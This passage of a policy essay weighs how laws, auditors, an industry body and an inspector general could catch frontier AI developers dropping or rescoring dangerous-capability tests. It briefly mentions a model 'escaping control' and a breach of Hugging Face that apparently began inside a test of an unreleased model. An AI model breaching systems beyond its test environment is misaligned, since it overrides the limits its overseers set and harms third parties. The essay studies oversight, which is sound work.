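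Changing the scoring rule is the hardest move to catch, because none of these laws requires the company to recalculate last year's score under the new rule. The recalculated score, 17%, is the only number that would show readers that the new model is more dangerous. The company might still break a rule against misleading people. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the FRONTIER Act would prohibit a developer from knowingly conveying "a false impression" in its report on a model. Both make an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A company that explained the new rule in an appendix would have a decent defence, though a regulator could answer that keeping the 70% threshold while changing what the percentage means is a material change to the framework.

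| | Notice of the change | A reason | The old figure, recalculated | An outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | If the framework changes materially | Yes, in the same case | No | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | If the framework changes materially | Yes, in the same case | No | No |
| EU AI Act and its code | To the AI Office, if the framework changes | Yes, in a log of changes | No | The AI Office can run its own evaluation |
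| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | If the framework changes materially | Yes, in the same case | No | Yearly for large developers; an IVO as well for very large ones |

The audits would also be slow. If a large developer stopped a test the day after a yearly audit, the next audit might not cover the gap for a year, and the company would then have 30 days to publish the report, so the public could wait 13 months. With an IVO reporting every six months, the wait would fall to about seven months.

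The bill requires smaller frontier developers to report assessments they conduct under a framework, but only large developers must have a framework, so a smaller company without one may have nothing to report.

The Under Secretary could close some of these gaps without new legislation. The bill lets the Under Secretary decide which framework changes count as material, set minimum standards for frameworks and prescribe the format of public reports. A rule could treat dropping or rescoring a test as a material change, and require each report to list the tests run, the number of attempts and last year's score recalculated with this year's method. The Under Secretary doesn't have to write such a rule, however, and a successor could repeal it.

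The bill would at least make redactions visible. A developer could black out a score to protect a trade secret or public safety, but it would have to describe and justify the redaction and send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. California also requires developers to describe and justify redactions, but lets them keep the unredacted copy.

All of this concerns catastrophic risk, which the bill defines mainly as mass casualties or at least $1 billion in damage from weapons, cyberattacks, serious crimes committed by a model, or a model escaping control. This definition excludes scores on general benchmarks, however a company selects them. It most likely also excludes tests of persuasion, the category OpenAI stopped tracking in 2025.

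### Government testers, an industry body and a voluntary accord

A government that runs its own tests does not depend on a developer's choice of tests. The UK's AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, both test frontier models and choose their own methods. They have mostly tested by agreement with developers, so a company can decline or limit what the testers see. Their results also don't show whether the company's own figures are complete. A government tester can also stop publishing a measure, as the military command in Afghanistan did.

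The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced on the same day as the FRONTIER Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown but would do little to help check developers' figures. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that it covers only incidents outside structured testing, in systems offered to other people. OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, disclosed two days before the bill was introduced, began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. Lieu, the California Democrat carrying the bill, is also drafting one on testing, auditing and disclosure.

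An industry body might move faster than a department. The usual model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that regulates American stockbrokers under the supervision of the SEC. Nearly all brokers who deal with the public must belong to it and fund it through fees, and it can demand their records, fine them or expel them. Its rules forbid a broker to leave a material fact out of an advertisement if the omission would make it misleading. An AI body with a similar rule could have objected to the 24%, and could pay its examiners more than the government does.

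FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so it can expel one without losing much of its income. A similar body for six frontier AI developers would depend on each for perhaps a sixth of its income. FINRA also works because Congress gave the SEC power over it, and in 2024 a federal appeals court limited FINRA's ability to expel a firm before the SEC has reviewed the decision. An AI version would need a public regulator with similar power.

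President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to Associated Press reports, but the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. A developer that left an unfavourable test out of its published results would risk embarrassment. The auditor may still be useful if the companies allow access to unpublished tests and public reporting on them, but that is a lot to expect from a voluntary agreement.

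### What the Commerce Department's inspector general could do

The Commerce Department's IG can already audit the department's AI testers. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, the same IG could audit the Under Secretary's office without any new power. The IG could check whether officials had licensed an IVO with ties to the industry, whether they reviewed disputed redactions within the 30 days allowed, and what they did when an IVO reported that a company had dropped a test.

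The IG would have good access to the files. The bill exempts assessment reports from freedom-of-information requests and restricts incident reports to staff who need to know, but neither provision mentions inspectors general, so neither should override the IG's right to agency records. The number of documents would also be manageable. If there were six very large developers, their IVOs would file at least 12 reports a year, and an auditor could compare each report with the previous one and list every test that had been dropped or whose scoring rule had changed.

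As with the 737 MAX, though, the IG could fault the regulator but not give the company orders, and would need a subpoena to get a test result that the developer never showed its IVO. The Commerce IG also oversees the census, the weather service and the patent office, and may not have staff who can tell whether a developer changed its test harness for a good reason or to get better results.

### The case for an inspector general for frontier AI

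Congress could create a special inspector general for frontier AI, as it did for Afghanistan and the bank rescue, and give the office a right to see developers' test records. The best reason to do so is that developers would not pay the inspector general. A developer would choose and pay its independent verification organization (IVO), and would decide what to redact before publishing the IVO's report. An inspector general would draw a public salary, choose what to examine and publish the findings directly.

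The office could also examine more than compliance. A yearly auditor starts from the company's own framework, while an IG could ask why that framework omits a test the company used to run. Sending every developer the same questions each quarter would make a missing answer easy to spot, which is how the inspector for Afghanistan noticed each time the military withdrew a figure. A special IG could also follow a model across departments, from the Commerce Department's tests to a purchase by the Pentagon. IG offices are used to handling confidential complaints, but Congress would have to extend protection against retaliation to the developers' employees.

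The most serious objection is the shortage of people who could do the work. Frontier developers, government testers and the future IVOs would all compete for the same few experts, and a federal office can rarely match a developer's pay. An office without these experts could do harm by confirming that a developer's scores were correct while missing a change in the scoring rule. The company could then quote the finding in its next launch post, much as the Social Security Administration announced that its audit had confirmed "significant" improvements.

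Trade secrets are a smaller obstacle than companies may claim, since IGs already handle classified material. But a detailed account of how a model fails a test on biological weapons could help someone build such a weapon, so much of an AI inspector's best evidence might never reach the public. An office that held every developer's dangerous-capability results would also be a tempting target for hackers.

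There is currently no comprehensive federal law on frontier AI for an inspector to duplicate, so the objection about duplication depends on what Congress does next. Under the FRONTIER Act, a very large developer would already answer to an auditor, an IVO, the Under Secretary, the EU and possibly several state attorneys general. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who heads the technology trade group CCIA, said at a December panel that the goal should be one harmonised national approach. He was talking about conflicting state laws, but another federal inspector would add to the same burden.

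An IG also could not order a developer to restore a test without becoming a regulator, so its reports would have an effect only if the Under Secretary, Congress or the company's customers acted on them. The President could presumably also dismiss the IG, and the Supreme Court's ruling in *Slaughter* makes it harder for Congress to prevent that.

A more modest change would amend the FRONTIER Act to require the Commerce Department's IG to publish a yearly list of the tests that very large developers have dropped or rescored, with the reasons they gave. The IG could compile the list from the department's files, with a handful of specialists and no new office. The list would omit smaller developers and any test a company had never mentioned to its IVO.
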